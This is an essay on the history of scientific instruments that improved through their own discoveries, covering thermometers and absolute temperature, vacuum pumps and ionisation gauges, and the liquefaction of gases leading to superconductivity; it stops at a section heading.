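# Scientific instruments that improve through the science they make possible

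## How an instrument can improve through its own discoveries

A scientific instrument is a device or technique that lets people observe, measure or produce something they otherwise could not. Examples include thermometers, telescopes, vacuum pumps, particle accelerators and lasers. Engineers often improve instruments with purer materials, cheaper electronics or a larger budget, but sometimes the improvement comes from the instrument's own results. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, used gas thermometers to develop a theory of heat, then used the theory to correct gas thermometers. An *instrument loop* is a cycle in which an instrument enables a discovery that helps people build a better instrument.

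The *return link* is the step that carries a discovery back into the design of an instrument. The *cycle time* is the time from the discovery to the improved instrument that uses it. *Outside inputs* are parts, materials, money or ideas that improve an instrument but did not come from its own science. Most instruments have had many of these, so the hard part of writing a case history is working out how much of the improvement came from the loop. The answer is relevant to an old dispute over whether instruments or theories drive scientific revolutions, and to a newer one over AI systems that speed up AI research.

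Feedback loops between science and its technology may be fairly modern. In *Building on What We Have Learned*, the philosopher Dudley Shapere (1998) describes a cycle in which a theory raises a problem, solving it requires particular apparatus, and the results lead scientists to change the theory, which starts the cycle again. Shapere thinks this was rare before the late nineteenth century, when scientists mostly studied isolated subjects and tended to keep a theory once they had one.

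### Three return links

A discovered effect can become a working part of an instrument, as the piezoelectric effect did in the quartz clock. In the late nineteenth century, Pierre and Jacques Curie discovered this effect, in which squeezing certain crystals produces a voltage. Borg (2020), in *Science, Labor and Scientific Progress*, recounts how engineers later used it to make quartz vibrate at a steady high frequency, and used the crystal in place of a pendulum. The best laboratory versions kept time to a hundredth of a millisecond a day. But the Curies did not use a clock to find the effect, so this is not a case of an instrument improving through its own discoveries.

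A theory can also explain what limits an instrument and show how to get around it. Shapere's example is the steam engine, which is more a source of power than an instrument, but the pattern applies to instruments too. Physicists worked out the concepts of temperature, energy and entropy after the engine's invention, and some later improvements to it depended on a clear understanding of those concepts.

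The remaining way discoveries can improve an instrument is by correcting it. Better measurements made with the instrument show how far off its own readings are. This looks suspicious because it seems to mean using a faulty instrument to check its own readings. The philosopher Hasok Chang worked through the best-studied case, the thermometer, in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

### Thermometers that disagreed

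To make a thermometer, an eighteenth-century craftsman marked the level of the liquid in freezing water, marked it again in boiling water, and divided the interval into equal degrees. Any two thermometers made this way agree at 0° and 100°. Nothing makes them agree in between. Lecture slides on Chang's book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce a comparison of three liquids:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
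|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water does worst as a thermometer liquid, partly because it shrinks as it warms from 0° to about 4° before expanding. Showing that mercury does better is difficult because of what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. An observer cannot see temperature (X) directly and infers it from the height of a liquid column (Y), using a law X = f(Y). Testing that law requires independent values of X, which only a thermometer can provide.

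In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to get around the problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature exactly halfway between the two. The halfway point on his 80-degree scale was 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. His argument assumed that a given amount of water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, but theorists of the day had no agreed reason to believe this. Most of them thought heat was a fluid called caloric. John Dalton's version of the caloric theory implied that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were lower.

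The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault, who published on the subject in 1847, gave up trying to prove any thermometer right. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes his more modest but more testable requirement that thermometers of one type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers did not meet it: when an air thermometer stood at 350°C, one made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5° and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°. Two air thermometers, one filled to about three-quarters of the pressure of the other, stayed within 0.3° of each other up to 340°. A thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide did less well, differing from the air thermometer by almost 3° at 320°.

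Regnault's test needed hardly any theory of heat, only the principle that a body has one temperature at a time. It could not show that air expands evenly with temperature, since a whole family of thermometers might agree and all be wrong. Regnault also used mercury thermometers, the type that had just failed the test, to measure the temperature of the air in the air thermometer's thin connecting tubes. According to NYU's slides, Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that a small error in their temperature hardly affected the final reading.

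### Absolute temperature and the return to the gas thermometer

Regnault used the air thermometer as his standard when he measured the pressure and latent heat of steam from 0° to 230°C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used these measurements to develop a new definition of temperature. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), Thomson praised the air thermometer for practical work but called its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it depended on the behaviour of one substance. Sadi Carnot had argued that when heat passes from a hot body to a cold one through a perfect engine, the work produced by each unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on the substance in the engine. Thomson therefore proposed defining the degree so that a unit of heat passing through a perfect engine would produce the same amount of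 work for every one-degree drop in temperature. With 0° and 100° held fixed, 200° on the air thermometer became about 180° on this scale.

The proposal did not last. Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a wheel, and James Joule's experiments convinced Thomson that an engine turns part of its heat into work. By 1854 Thomson had a second definition, which is in essence the one physicists kept. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at the higher temperature and gives out Q₂ at the lower, the temperatures stand in the same ratio:

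T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition needed a connection to real apparatus, which an ideal gas provided. If all the heat that a gas absorbs while expanding at constant temperature turns into work, a thermometer filled with that gas shows absolute temperature exactly. Joule and Thomson measured how far real gases differ from an ideal gas by forcing them through a porous plug. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature as it went in. *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (Joule and Thomson, 1854) reports that air at 17°C cooled by 0.26° for each atmosphere of pressure lost. Carbon dioxide cooled almost five times as much as air, according to the figures in the fourth paper of the series (1862).

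The two men used the cooling of air and Regnault's data on its expansion to estimate that water freezes at 273.72 degrees above absolute zero. The modern figure is 273.15. They also calculated how far an air thermometer should deviate from the absolute scale. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature* slides, the error was 0.04° at 40°C and 0.41° at 300°C. They had corrected the gas thermometer using one further experiment and a theory of heat that drew on the gas thermometer's own data.

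### Why the circle is not vicious

The obvious objection is that Joule and Thomson read the cooling off ordinary thermometers, whose scale was the very thing in question.

Part of the reply is that air departs only slightly from ideal behaviour, and a small error in a small correction hardly matters. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where T is the absolute temperature and φ measures the departure from the ideal. They estimated φ from the Joule–Thomson results as 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³, where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ the temperature of melting ice. For this estimate they had to use air-thermometer readings in place of T. If the reading at 300°C is wrong by 0.4°, φ changes by about 0.2 per cent of its value, which changes a correction of 0.4° by roughly a thousandth of a degree. Recalibrating the thermometer and estimating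 φ again produces a still smaller change.

The rest of the reply is that the corrections drew on new evidence. Joule and Thomson remarked that one could learn nothing about absolute temperature from even a complete record of a gas's pressure in every state. Measurements of heat could provide that information, and the plug experiment measured a thermal effect. The calculation could also have failed in ways that people would have noticed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* slides on Chang's later chapters compare the procedure to Newton's method for solving equations, in which each guess yields a better one if the starting point is good, but the guesses may diverge if it is not. Physicists had to check, gas by gas, that the corrections shrank and that different gases ended up on the same scale. Joule and Thomson stopped after a single small correction, which was not enough to establish this.

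Chang calls the general process *epistemic iteration*, in which people build each stage of knowledge on the previous one to improve on it by some standard, such as accuracy or scope. In *enrichment*, they keep the earlier system and add to it, as when makers put numbers on a device that had only shown hotter and colder. In *self-correction*, they use the earlier system to find its faults. Chang compares this to using scratched glasses to see their own scratches.

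Chang declines to say that the thermometer has moved closer to the truth, because nobody can compare a reading with a true temperature obtained some other way. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts that measurement runs in loops, both over decades and within a single calibration, but argues that successful loops do reveal fixed points in the world. Isaac's two signs of success are convergence, where methods built on different assumptions produce the same number, and precision, where repeated readings fall closer together. Experimenters can redefine a category, but they cannot make two measurements agree by convention, and no convention would narrow the spread of readings if what they were measuring were unstable. Robert Millikan measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance, to four significant figures in 1911, and by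 2014 physicists had measured it to more than nine.

Isaac's argument is persuasive for a long record like that one, but early agreement between methods deserves more caution. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces a current when heated, after checking it against an air thermometer. He got −40.5°C, and according to NYU's slides six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. The modern value is −38.8°C, so the methods agreed with each other better than any of them agreed with the modern value.

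### Surplus knowledge

Borg treats the loop as the reason science accumulates knowledge. Human labour can produce more than it uses up, and when the surplus consists of tools, they improve the next round of work. Borg argues that science does the same with knowledge. A discovery counts as *surplus knowledge* if researchers used existing knowledge to make it and if it improves that knowledge by adding to it, clarifying something vague or exposing an error. A discovery that took no labour, such as aliens landing on somebody's doorstep, would not count.

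Scientists reinvest the surplus largely by building it into instruments. Knowledge in this form has advantages over knowledge in a person's head. Biology limits how sharp human eyesight can become, but a detector can keep improving. People can use a device without knowing everything that went into it. A device also lasts, and the next builder can modify its design. Borg describes several such modifications to the mass spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by their mass. Electronic detectors began to replace photographic plates in the 1940s, and a computer first tabulated the output in 1958. By the 1970s a machine could record several hundred spectra in half an hour, compared with the few an hour that an operator had recorded twenty or thirty years earlier.

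However, detectors and computers did not come out of mass spectrometry, so the argument is weaker as an explanation of how particular instruments improve. Borg deliberately counts all of science and technology as one stock. This suits an explanation of why science in general progresses, but it makes nearly every improved instrument an example of reinvestment, wherever the improvement came from. Borg acknowledges this difficulty, noting that what Galileo learned about the moon's surface did not help make a better telescope. Chang's thermometers are the model of a strictly recursive case, but such cases capture only part of how instruments develop. More often, a discovery made with one instrument improves another, and any loop passes through a whole family of instruments.

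### A test for instrument loops

Calling something a loop is cheap unless the claim comes with particulars. Four questions supply them:

1. What was the discovery, and which instrument made it possible?
2. Which part or design did it change?
3. How long was the cycle time?
4. What came from outside?

Measurements with the gas thermometer showed how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour, and these results changed the calibration of its scale. How long this cycle took depends on which event counts as its end. Joule and Thomson had a table of corrections by 1854, seven years after Regnault published, but the method of repeated recalibration dates from 1887. Even in this case, a good deal of the science came from other sources. Carnot's theory grew out of steam engines, and Joule's argument that heat and work can be converted into each other rested on experiments with friction and electrical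 machines.

Borg gives a later, more typical case, in which an instrument improved through both its own discoveries and outside technology. Nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers identify molecules by the way atomic nuclei respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field. In 1957 researchers using early models detected a signal from carbon-13, which could give a direct view of the carbon skeleton of organic molecules. Only 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13 and its signal is weak, so chemists could not use it routinely until the manufacturer Varian brought out a spectrometer for the purpose in 1972, a cycle time of fifteen years. Stronger magnets and steadier fields helped, as did a computer, a technology from outside the field, which pulled the signal out of the noise.

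## Vacuum pumps, gas discharges and the vacuum tube

A vacuum pump removes gas from a closed vessel, and a vacuum gauge measures how much is left. From the 1850s, both improved alongside the discharge tube, a glass tube in which an electric current passes through thin gas. Physicists wanted better pumps to study discharges, and these studies led them to discover X-rays and the electron. Engineers then applied electron physics to radio tubes, and one kind of radio tube also worked very well as a vacuum gauge.

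Pressures in this field are usually given in torr. One torr is the pressure of a column of mercury one millimetre high, and the atmosphere exerts 760 torr.

### From piston pumps to Crookes's tubes

For two centuries pumps got easier to use but not much better at removing gas. Redhead's *History of Vacuum Devices* gives a pressure of about 6 torr for the piston pump that Robert Hooke built for Robert Boyle in 1658–59, and 0.5 torr for the pump that won first prize at London's Great Exhibition of 1851. Most vacuum experiments of the period were mechanical and did not need lower pressures.

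Research on gas discharges led to better vacuum pumps. In 1854 Julius Plücker, a physicist at the University of Bonn, asked his glassblower, Heinrich Geissler, for a pump that would let him study discharges at low pressure. Geissler used a column of mercury as the piston and reached 0.1 torr in 1855. In Hermann Sprengel's pump of 1865, drops of mercury fell down a glass tube and carried away gas trapped between them. William Crookes and his assistant Charles Gimingham improved Sprengel's pump in the 1870s. They replaced rubber connections with ground glass, heated the apparatus to drive gas out of its walls, and eventually ran seven falls of mercury at once, reaching about 2 × 10⁻⁵ torr.

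Nobody can read a pressure that low directly off a mercury column. McLeod's gauge, invented in 1874, compressed a sample of the gas until its pressure was easy to read. The user worked out the original pressure from Boyle's law, by which squeezing a gas into a thousandth of its volume raises its pressure a thousandfold. The method fails for water vapour, which condenses when compressed, so the pressures published at the time may have been lower than the true ones.

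### X-rays and the electron

J. J. Thomson's *Cathode Rays* (1897) credits Plücker with the first record of cathode rays, in 1859, when he saw a green glow on the glass near the negative electrode, or cathode. Late in 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays while experimenting with a discharge tube. X-rays come from where cathode rays strike the tube's glass or metal.

Physicists still disagreed about what cathode rays were. Nearly all German physicists thought they were a process in the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Others thought they were negatively charged particles, but an experiment by Heinrich Hertz counted against this. Hertz sent the rays between two metal plates connected to a battery. Such particles should have bent towards the positive plate, but the rays went straight.

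Thomson repeated the experiment and at first got the same result. Then he pumped out more of the gas, and the rays bent. His plates were 5 cm long and 1.5 cm apart, and he could detect the bending with as little as two volts between them.

The leftover gas explains the difference. Cathode rays passing through gas break its molecules into positive and negative charges. These drift to the plates of opposite charge, where they cancel most of the electric field between the plates. In a later account, reprinted in *Elements and Atoms*, Thomson compared the gas to the metal cover that screens an electroscope, a charge detector, from outside electric forces. A better vacuum contains too few charges to cancel the field. Thomson also saw the screening build up. At the pressure where the deflection first appeared, the spot of light jumped aside when he connected the battery, then crept back. This is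 good evidence for the explanation, since rays that did not respond to electric fields would not have jumped at all.

Thomson went on to measure the particles' mass m relative to their charge e. He collected the charge Q that the rays delivered, measured the heat W that they produced, and found the radius ρ of their curved path in a magnetic field H. If the particles travel at speed v, then

½(m/e)v² = W/Q and mv/e = Hρ

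and eliminating v gives m/e = (Hρ)²Q/2W. The ratio was much smaller than for the charged atoms in electrolysis and did not depend on the gas in the tube, as Thomson, in *On the Masses of the Ions in Gases at Low Pressures* (1899), later summarised. The particles were what physicists now call electrons. This method did not use the electric deflection, although a second one did, so Thomson needed the better vacuum to answer Hertz but not for every part of the discovery.

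### Diodes and triodes

In the American Vacuum Society's *Vacuum Science & Technology Timeline*, the work that led to the radio tube began before the discovery of the electron. Thomas Edison noticed in 1883 that a current could cross the vacuum inside a light bulb from the hot filament. In 1896, a year before Thomson's discovery, John Ambrose Fleming reported that such a lamp let current through in only one direction. He patented it as a radio detector in 1905. Electron physics explained a device that had already come out of the lamp industry. The hot filament gives off electrons, and a positive plate attracts them.

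A tube with these two electrodes is a diode. In 1906 Lee de Forest introduced the audion, a triode, which adds a wire grid between the filament and the plate. Small changes in the grid's voltage produce matching changes in a much larger current to the plate, so the tube can amplify a signal.

Early triodes contained enough gas to make them unreliable. At around 20 to 30 volts, electrons crossing the tube began to ionise the gas by knocking electrons off its atoms. The additional charges made the tube more sensitive but also erratic. Two tubes of the same design behaved differently, and a single tube changed as heat drove gas out of its glass and metal. At higher voltages the tube filled with a blue glow and stopped working. In 1912 Harold Arnold, who was working on telephone amplifiers, and Irving Langmuir of General Electric each realised that removing the gas would solve the problem. Below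 a few hundred-thousandths of a torr, the current no longer depended on the pressure. It grew as the voltage to the power 3/2, and tubes became predictable enough for manufacturers to sell them in quantity.

A patent dispute left an unusually full record of where this improvement came from. In *De Forest Radio Co. v. General Electric Co.* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the high-vacuum tube was an application of existing scientific knowledge. It rejected General Electric's argument that engineers had believed a tube needed gas to carry the current, and that Langmuir had made an invention by removing it. In 1910, Julius Lilienfeld had published a method for reaching extreme vacuum and the finding that, below a certain gas density, discharges stopped depending on that density. When Arnold first saw a de Forest triode, on 14 November 1912, he immediately said that a higher vacuum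 would make it good enough for transcontinental telephony.

The judges were deciding whether Langmuir deserved a patent, and an appeals court had ruled the other way. Still, Lilienfeld's paper and Arnold's reaction are good evidence that discharge physics fed back into the triode, with a cycle time of about two years. De Forest took a more practical route. He had noticed the blue glow and had some of his tubes pumped out again while hot, and by August 1912 his employer was running them at 54 volts. The Court thought it didn't matter whether he knew why this worked.

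X-ray tubes improved in the same way. According to Lafferty (1981), in *Vacuum*, early tubes needed some gas to produce electrons, so the current, voltage and gas pressure all depended on one another, and radiologists often kept several tubes at different pressures. In 1913 William Coolidge combined a high vacuum with a hot tungsten filament, which let the operator set the current and voltage separately.

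### How a diffusion pump works

Lafferty describes a pump as a hole that molecules wander into and do not return from. The pump cannot pull gas out of a vessel. Getting molecules to enter the pump and not return takes some design at low pressure, because they rarely hit one another and mostly fly from wall to wall.

Wolfgang Gaede and Langmuir independently invented the mercury diffusion pump, which has no moving parts, in 1915–16. A heater at the bottom boils the mercury, and the vapour rises through a central pipe and leaves a nozzle as a fast jet aimed back down the pump. Gas molecules drift in from the vessel, and the jet knocks them towards the outlet, where an ordinary mechanical pump removes them. The mercury vapour condenses on the cooled outer wall and runs back to the boiler.

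Some vapour from a diffusion pump strays back into the vessel. Users of mercury pumps needed a trap cooled by liquid air to catch it, and with the trap they could reach 10⁻⁷ torr. In 1928 Cecil Burch replaced the mercury with oils that hardly evaporate at room temperature. However, hot oil breaks down and gives off gases. Kenneth Hickman's group in Rochester, New York, dealt with this in 1936 by heating the returning oil in stages, so that the impurities boiled off before the oil fed the jet nearest the vessel.

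### The triode as a gauge

Otto von Baeyer showed in 1909 that a triode could measure pressure, and Oliver Buckley developed the idea into a practical gauge in 1916. The grid has a positive voltage, usually a little over 100 volts, and attracts electrons from the filament. On the way they ionise some of the gas, and the plate, which is slightly negative, collects the positive ions. The effect that spoiled gassy radio tubes had become the gauge's signal:

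i₊ = K p i₋

Here i₊ is the ion current, i₋ the electron current, p the pressure, and K a sensitivity that the user finds by calibration. Buckley's patent, *Method and apparatus for measuring gas-pressures* (1921), gives measuring the pressure inside vacuum tubes as an example of the gauge's use. Some gauges were little more than radio tubes with an opening. ASE Museo EdelPro's *D-79510* describes one that Western Electric made from the electrodes of a standard triode, with a glass pipe on top to admit the gas. At an electron current of 21 milliamperes, the pressure in torr was about five times the ion current in amperes, so 10⁻⁸ torr produced about two billionths of an ampere.

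For more than thirty years, hardly any gauge of this kind read below 10⁻⁸ torr, no matter how good the pumps were. Most people in the field assumed the pumps were at fault.

### How long a surface stays clean

The evidence against the gauges came from physicists who studied clean metal surfaces. They cared about pressure because gas settles on a surface and changes its properties. Two formulas, both in Baglin and Kersevan (2024), in *Vacuum systems*, show how much difference the pressure makes. The mean free path λ is the average distance that a molecule travels before it hits another:

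λ = kT / (√2 π d² P)

P is the pressure, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and d the diameter of a molecule. The time t for a single layer of gas to cover a clean surface is the number of molecules in the layer divided by the rate at which they arrive:

t = θ / (¼ n v)

θ is about 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, n is the number of molecules per unit volume, equal to P/kT, and v is their average speed. For nitrogen at 300 K, v is about 476 metres per second. If every molecule sticks where it lands, the results are:

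| | 10⁻⁶ torr | 10⁻¹⁰ torr |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules per cm³ | 32 billion | 3.2 million |
| Mean free path | about 50 m | about 500 km |
| Time to cover a surface | 2.6 seconds | about 7 hours |

At 10⁻⁸ torr, a surface should be covered with gas molecules in a little over four minutes. In the 1930s and 1940s, physicists who tracked how easily metals gave off electrons found changes that were too slow for that pressure. Lange, in *Gauges for ultrahigh vacuum*, adds that surface conditions sometimes kept changing while the gauge reading stayed the same. Neither observation could settle whether the gauges were wrong, since a surface also stays clean longer if many of the molecules bounce off.

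### Nottingham's X-rays and the Bayard–Alpert gauge

Wayne Nottingham proposed the answer at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1947. Electrons hitting the gauge's grid produce weak X-rays. Some of these strike the plate that collects the ions and knock electrons out of it. A negative charge leaving the plate produces the same meter reading as a positive charge arriving, so the gauge shows a small current even when there is almost no gas. In the old design the plate was a large cylinder surrounding everything else, and it caught most of the X-rays.

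Partly to test this idea, Robert Bayard and Daniel Alpert at Westinghouse moved the gauge's filament outside the grid and replaced the cylinder with a fine wire down the middle. The wire caught few X-rays but still collected most of the ions formed inside the grid. Alpert, in *Ultrahigh Vacuum*, gives the new lower limit as 5 or 6 × 10⁻¹¹ torr. Jousten, in *Ultrahigh vacuum gauges*, says the limit improved by a factor of 100, while Lange says about 500.

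Lange also reproduces measurements that support the X-ray explanation. The chance that an electron ionises a gas molecule peaks between 50 and 150 volts. At very low pressures, however, the current in both gauges kept rising with the grid voltage, roughly as its 1.6th power, and it was far smaller in the new gauge. Other laboratories were doing similar work. In April 1950 J. Lander of Bell Telephone Laboratories applied for a patent on an ionisation gauge, *Apparatus for measuring gas pressures*, and Alpert counts at least three new gauges from this period.

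This is a true instrument loop, because physicists discovered X-rays with discharge tubes and later used X-rays to explain a fault in a gauge descended from those tubes. The loop closed 55 years after Röntgen's discovery and only three years after Nottingham's proposal. Much of the delay was avoidable. Redhead reports that by the late 1930s, engineers who designed high-power radio tubes understood very well that X-rays released electrons from the grid. These engineers worked closely with the vacuum specialists but apparently never discussed the effect with them.

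The better gauge then exposed another fault. Redhead, a gauge designer as well as a historian, added an extra electrode to a Bayard–Alpert gauge to separate the true ion current from the false one. The false current was much larger than X-rays could explain and varied by several orders of magnitude. Most of the excess came from ions that electrons knocked loose from gas stuck to the grid. According to Lange, an ordinary gauge in oxygen at 10⁻⁹ torr could read five times too high even with a strong electron current, and a hundred times too high with a weak one. This is close to what Chang calls self-correction, since physicists found the gauge's fault with a modified version of the same gauge.

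### A pump that took a century

Plücker noticed in 1858 that a discharge uses up gas. Some gases reacted with the platinum cathode and the products settled on the glass, so the vacuum improved by itself. For decades this was mostly a nuisance. Frans Penning's gauge of 1937, which used a magnet to keep a discharge going at low pressure, removed some of the gas it was supposed to measure. In 1958 Louis Hall deliberately used the effect in the sputter-ion pump. Baglin (2026), in *Vacuum in Accelerators for Mechanical & Materials Engineering*, explains that electrons spiral around a magnetic field and ionise the gas, and the ions crash into a titanium cathode. The titanium they knock off binds most gases chemically, while gases that do not react are buried in the cathode. It took a hundred years for an observation from the discharge experiments that Geissler's pump had made possible to lead to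 a new kind of pump.

### What lamps and radio contributed

Most of the money for these improvements came from outside physics. By the end of the 1870s, Edison's lamp factory was using Crookes's methods, with two Sprengel pumps, a Geissler pump and a McLeod gauge, and reached about 10⁻³ torr. Those pumps were slow and needed an operator, so lamp makers wanted motor-driven ones, and they bought Gaede's rotary mercury pump of 1905 in large numbers. Radio also became a mass market during the First World War, when a San Francisco firm claimed to make 50,000 tubes a month for the US Navy.

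These industries supplied money, manufacturing skill and tungsten filaments, all of which count as outside inputs. But they were also part of the loop between instruments and science. Edison's engineers learned their pumping methods from Crookes, and the radio tube led to the ionisation gauge. Counting everything that passed through a factory as an outside input would therefore understate how much the instruments improved through the science they made possible.

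By about 1920, a diffusion pump with a cold trap gave tube makers all the vacuum they needed, so they had little reason to go below 10⁻⁸ torr. The researchers who needed lower pressures were studying surfaces and atomic collisions, although many of them worked at Westinghouse, General Electric and Bell. The loop between science and instruments explains the gauges better than the pumps, which owed more to industrial customers and to machining. Gaede's molecular pump of 1913, for example, used a fast rotor to sweep molecules towards the outlet. The physics was sound, but Redhead notes that few people used such pumps until the 1970s, because engineers could not yet reliably build high-speed machinery with the narrow gaps the pumps required.

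### Vacuum now

Ultrahigh vacuum, which Lange defines as a pressure below 10⁻⁸ torr, is now routine. Alpert recalled in 1963 that it had let his colleagues keep surfaces clean for hours, days or even weeks, and that none of them had foreseen its uses in other fields. Electron microscopes need a vacuum so that gas does not scatter the beam, and accelerators need one so that particles can circulate for hours. Dylla, in *The development of ultrahigh and extreme high vacuum technology for physics research*, describes vacuum technology and large physics machines as each contributing to the other.

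Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, still use Bayard–Alpert gauges. Baglin puts the X-ray limit of versions with a thin collector at about 2 × 10⁻¹² millibar, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹² torr. Turbomolecular pumps, which are related to Gaede's molecular pump, have blades that spin up to 40,000 times a minute. They bring sections of CERN's accelerators down from atmospheric pressure before ion pumps take over.

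The lowest pressure that Baglin and Kersevan report is about 10⁻¹⁷ pascal, or 8 × 10⁻²⁰ torr, some twenty million times lower than the X-ray limit of the thin-wire gauge. Physicists infer it from CERN's BASE experiment rather than from a conventional gauge. The experiment stores antiprotons, the antimatter counterparts of protons, in a very cold trap made of electric and magnetic fields. Antiprotons are annihilated when they meet gas molecules, so the rate at which they disappear shows how much gas is left.

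## Low temperatures, from liquefied gases to superconducting magnets

Low-temperature physics relied heavily on vacuum technology. James Dewar's flask keeps a liquefied gas cold with a vacuum between two glass walls, and pumping away the vapour above a liquid lowers the liquid's boiling point. In return, a surface as cold as liquid helium works as a vacuum pump, because it freezes almost every gas out of a vessel. The study of cold also improved its own instruments. Physicists used each liquefied gas to liquefy the next, and with the last of them, helium, they discovered superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials below a certain temperature, magnetic field and current. Decades later, engineers made magnets from superconductors, and physicists now use these magnets to test new superconductors.

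### How expansion cools a gas

The molecules of a gas attract one another slightly. When the gas expands through a valve, they move apart against this attraction and slow down, which cools the gas. Joule and Thomson measured this effect with their porous plug. *Basics of Low-temperature Refrigeration* (Alekseev, 2015) gives the example of nitrogen escaping from a cylinder at 200 bar. If the cylinder starts at room temperature, the gas comes out about 30°C colder. If it starts at 200 K, or about −73°C, the drop is more than 70°C.

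Above a certain temperature, which differs from gas to gas, repulsion between colliding molecules outweighs attraction, and the gas warms as it expands. This temperature is roughly 200 K for hydrogen and 45 K for helium, so releasing either gas through a valve at room temperature cannot liquefy it. Just below 45 K, helium cools only a little. According to Alekseev, it must enter the valve below about 8 K for any of it to liquefy. Liquefiers reach this temperature with a heat exchanger, in which the expanded gas flows back past the incoming gas and cools it.

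A gas also cools when it pushes a piston or turns a turbine, because it gives up energy as work. This works at any temperature and wastes less energy. Large helium plants do most of their cooling with turbines.

### From oxygen to helium

In 1877 Louis Cailletet in France and Raoul Pictet in Switzerland produced traces of liquid oxygen, one of the "permanent" gases that Michael Faraday and others had failed to liquefy. Pictet used liquid sulphur dioxide to cool carbon dioxide, and the carbon dioxide to cool the oxygen. Geballe (1993), in *Superconductivity*, traces the discovery of superconductivity to these experiments.

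Liquid air boils at about 80 K, well below the temperature at which hydrogen starts to cool on expansion. In 1898 Dewar used it to precool compressed hydrogen and obtained liquid hydrogen, which boils at 20 K and is cold enough to precool helium. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes liquefied hydrogen at Leiden in 1906 and helium, at 4.2 K, on 10 July 1908. He obtained 60 millilitres of liquid helium, which van Delft (2008), in *Little cup of helium, big science*, describes as enough for a small teacup.

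The return link is easy to see here, because the liquid that one apparatus produced became a working part of the next. Hydrogen was liquefied 21 years after oxygen, and helium ten years after that. Theory also helped, as Johannes van der Waals's law let Onnes estimate from measurements on helium gas how cold it would have to be to liquefy. Onnes also had a laboratory on a scale that few others could match. Lehrstuhl für Kälte- und Kryotechnik's *Liquefaction 102 years* (2010) notes that fifteen years passed before anyone else liquefied helium.

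### What cold costs

A perfect refrigerator is Carnot's engine run backwards. It takes heat Q_cold from an object at temperature T_cold, uses work W, and releases Q_hot = Q_cold + W into a room at T_hot. By Thomson's definition of temperature, Q_hot / Q_cold = T_hot / T_cold, so the least work for each unit of heat removed is

W / Q_cold = (T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold

For a room at 300 K, this gives:

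| Temperature | Typical coolant | Ideal work per joule of heat removed |
|---|---|---|
| 77 K | liquid nitrogen | 2.9 joules |
| 4.2 K | liquid helium | 70 joules |
| 1.9 K | helium under reduced pressure | 157 joules |

Even an ideal refrigerator needs more than twice as much work to remove the same heat at 1.9 K as at 4.2 K. Real refrigerators need more, and *Cryostat Design* (2015) puts the best large ones at about 30 per cent of the ideal efficiency at 4.2 K and about 15 per cent at 1.8 K, where removing one watt of heat takes about a kilowatt of power.

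### The discovery of superconductivity

Onnes wanted to measure the electrical resistance of metals in liquid helium partly because a platinum wire, whose resistance falls steadily as it cools, makes a handier thermometer than a bulb of helium gas. He also wanted to settle a dispute about how resistance behaves near absolute zero. Kelvin had suggested in 1902 that electrons would lose their mobility there, so that a metal's resistance would climb to infinity.

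Dirk van Delft and Peter Kes, writing in Physics Today (2010), reconstructed the experiments from Onnes's notebooks, whose wrong date and terrible handwriting had misled earlier researchers. In December 1910 the Leiden team found that the resistance of platinum fell until 4.25 K and then stayed constant, which ruled out Kelvin's idea. Onnes blamed impurities for the remaining resistance, so he turned to mercury, which his laboratory could purify by distillation. On 8 April 1911 he noted that its resistance at about 3 K was practically zero.

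Onnes had expected the resistance of a very pure metal to vanish, but he had not expected it to return so suddenly when the team warmed the mercury. In October they measured a jump from less than a millionth of an ohm to a tenth of an ohm within 0.01 K. The next year they added other metals to some mercury and its resistance still vanished, so much of the work of purifying it had been unnecessary.

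In *Liquefaction of gases and discovery of superconductivity*, Reif-Acherman calls the liquefaction of helium indispensable to the discovery of superconductivity. That seems right, since mercury becomes superconducting at almost exactly helium's boiling point, and no other liquid gets that cold.

### Why Onnes's magnet failed

A superconducting coil could carry a large current without heating up, so it could produce a strong magnetic field without the power and cooling that a copper coil needs. Onnes spoke of reaching 100,000 gauss (10 tesla), about 200,000 times the Earth's field. On 17 January 1914, his team found that lead at 4.25 K stopped superconducting in a field of only 600 gauss (0.06 tesla).

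A lead coil's own field is enough to destroy its superconductivity. Inside a long coil with n turns per metre and a current I, the field is B = μ₀nI, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. Reaching 10 tesla takes about 8 million ampere-turns per metre, but the lead would lose its superconductivity at about 48,000. Working below that limit that spring, the team started a current of 0.6 amperes in a closed loop of lead wire and saw no decrease in an hour.

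### Fifty years to find a better material

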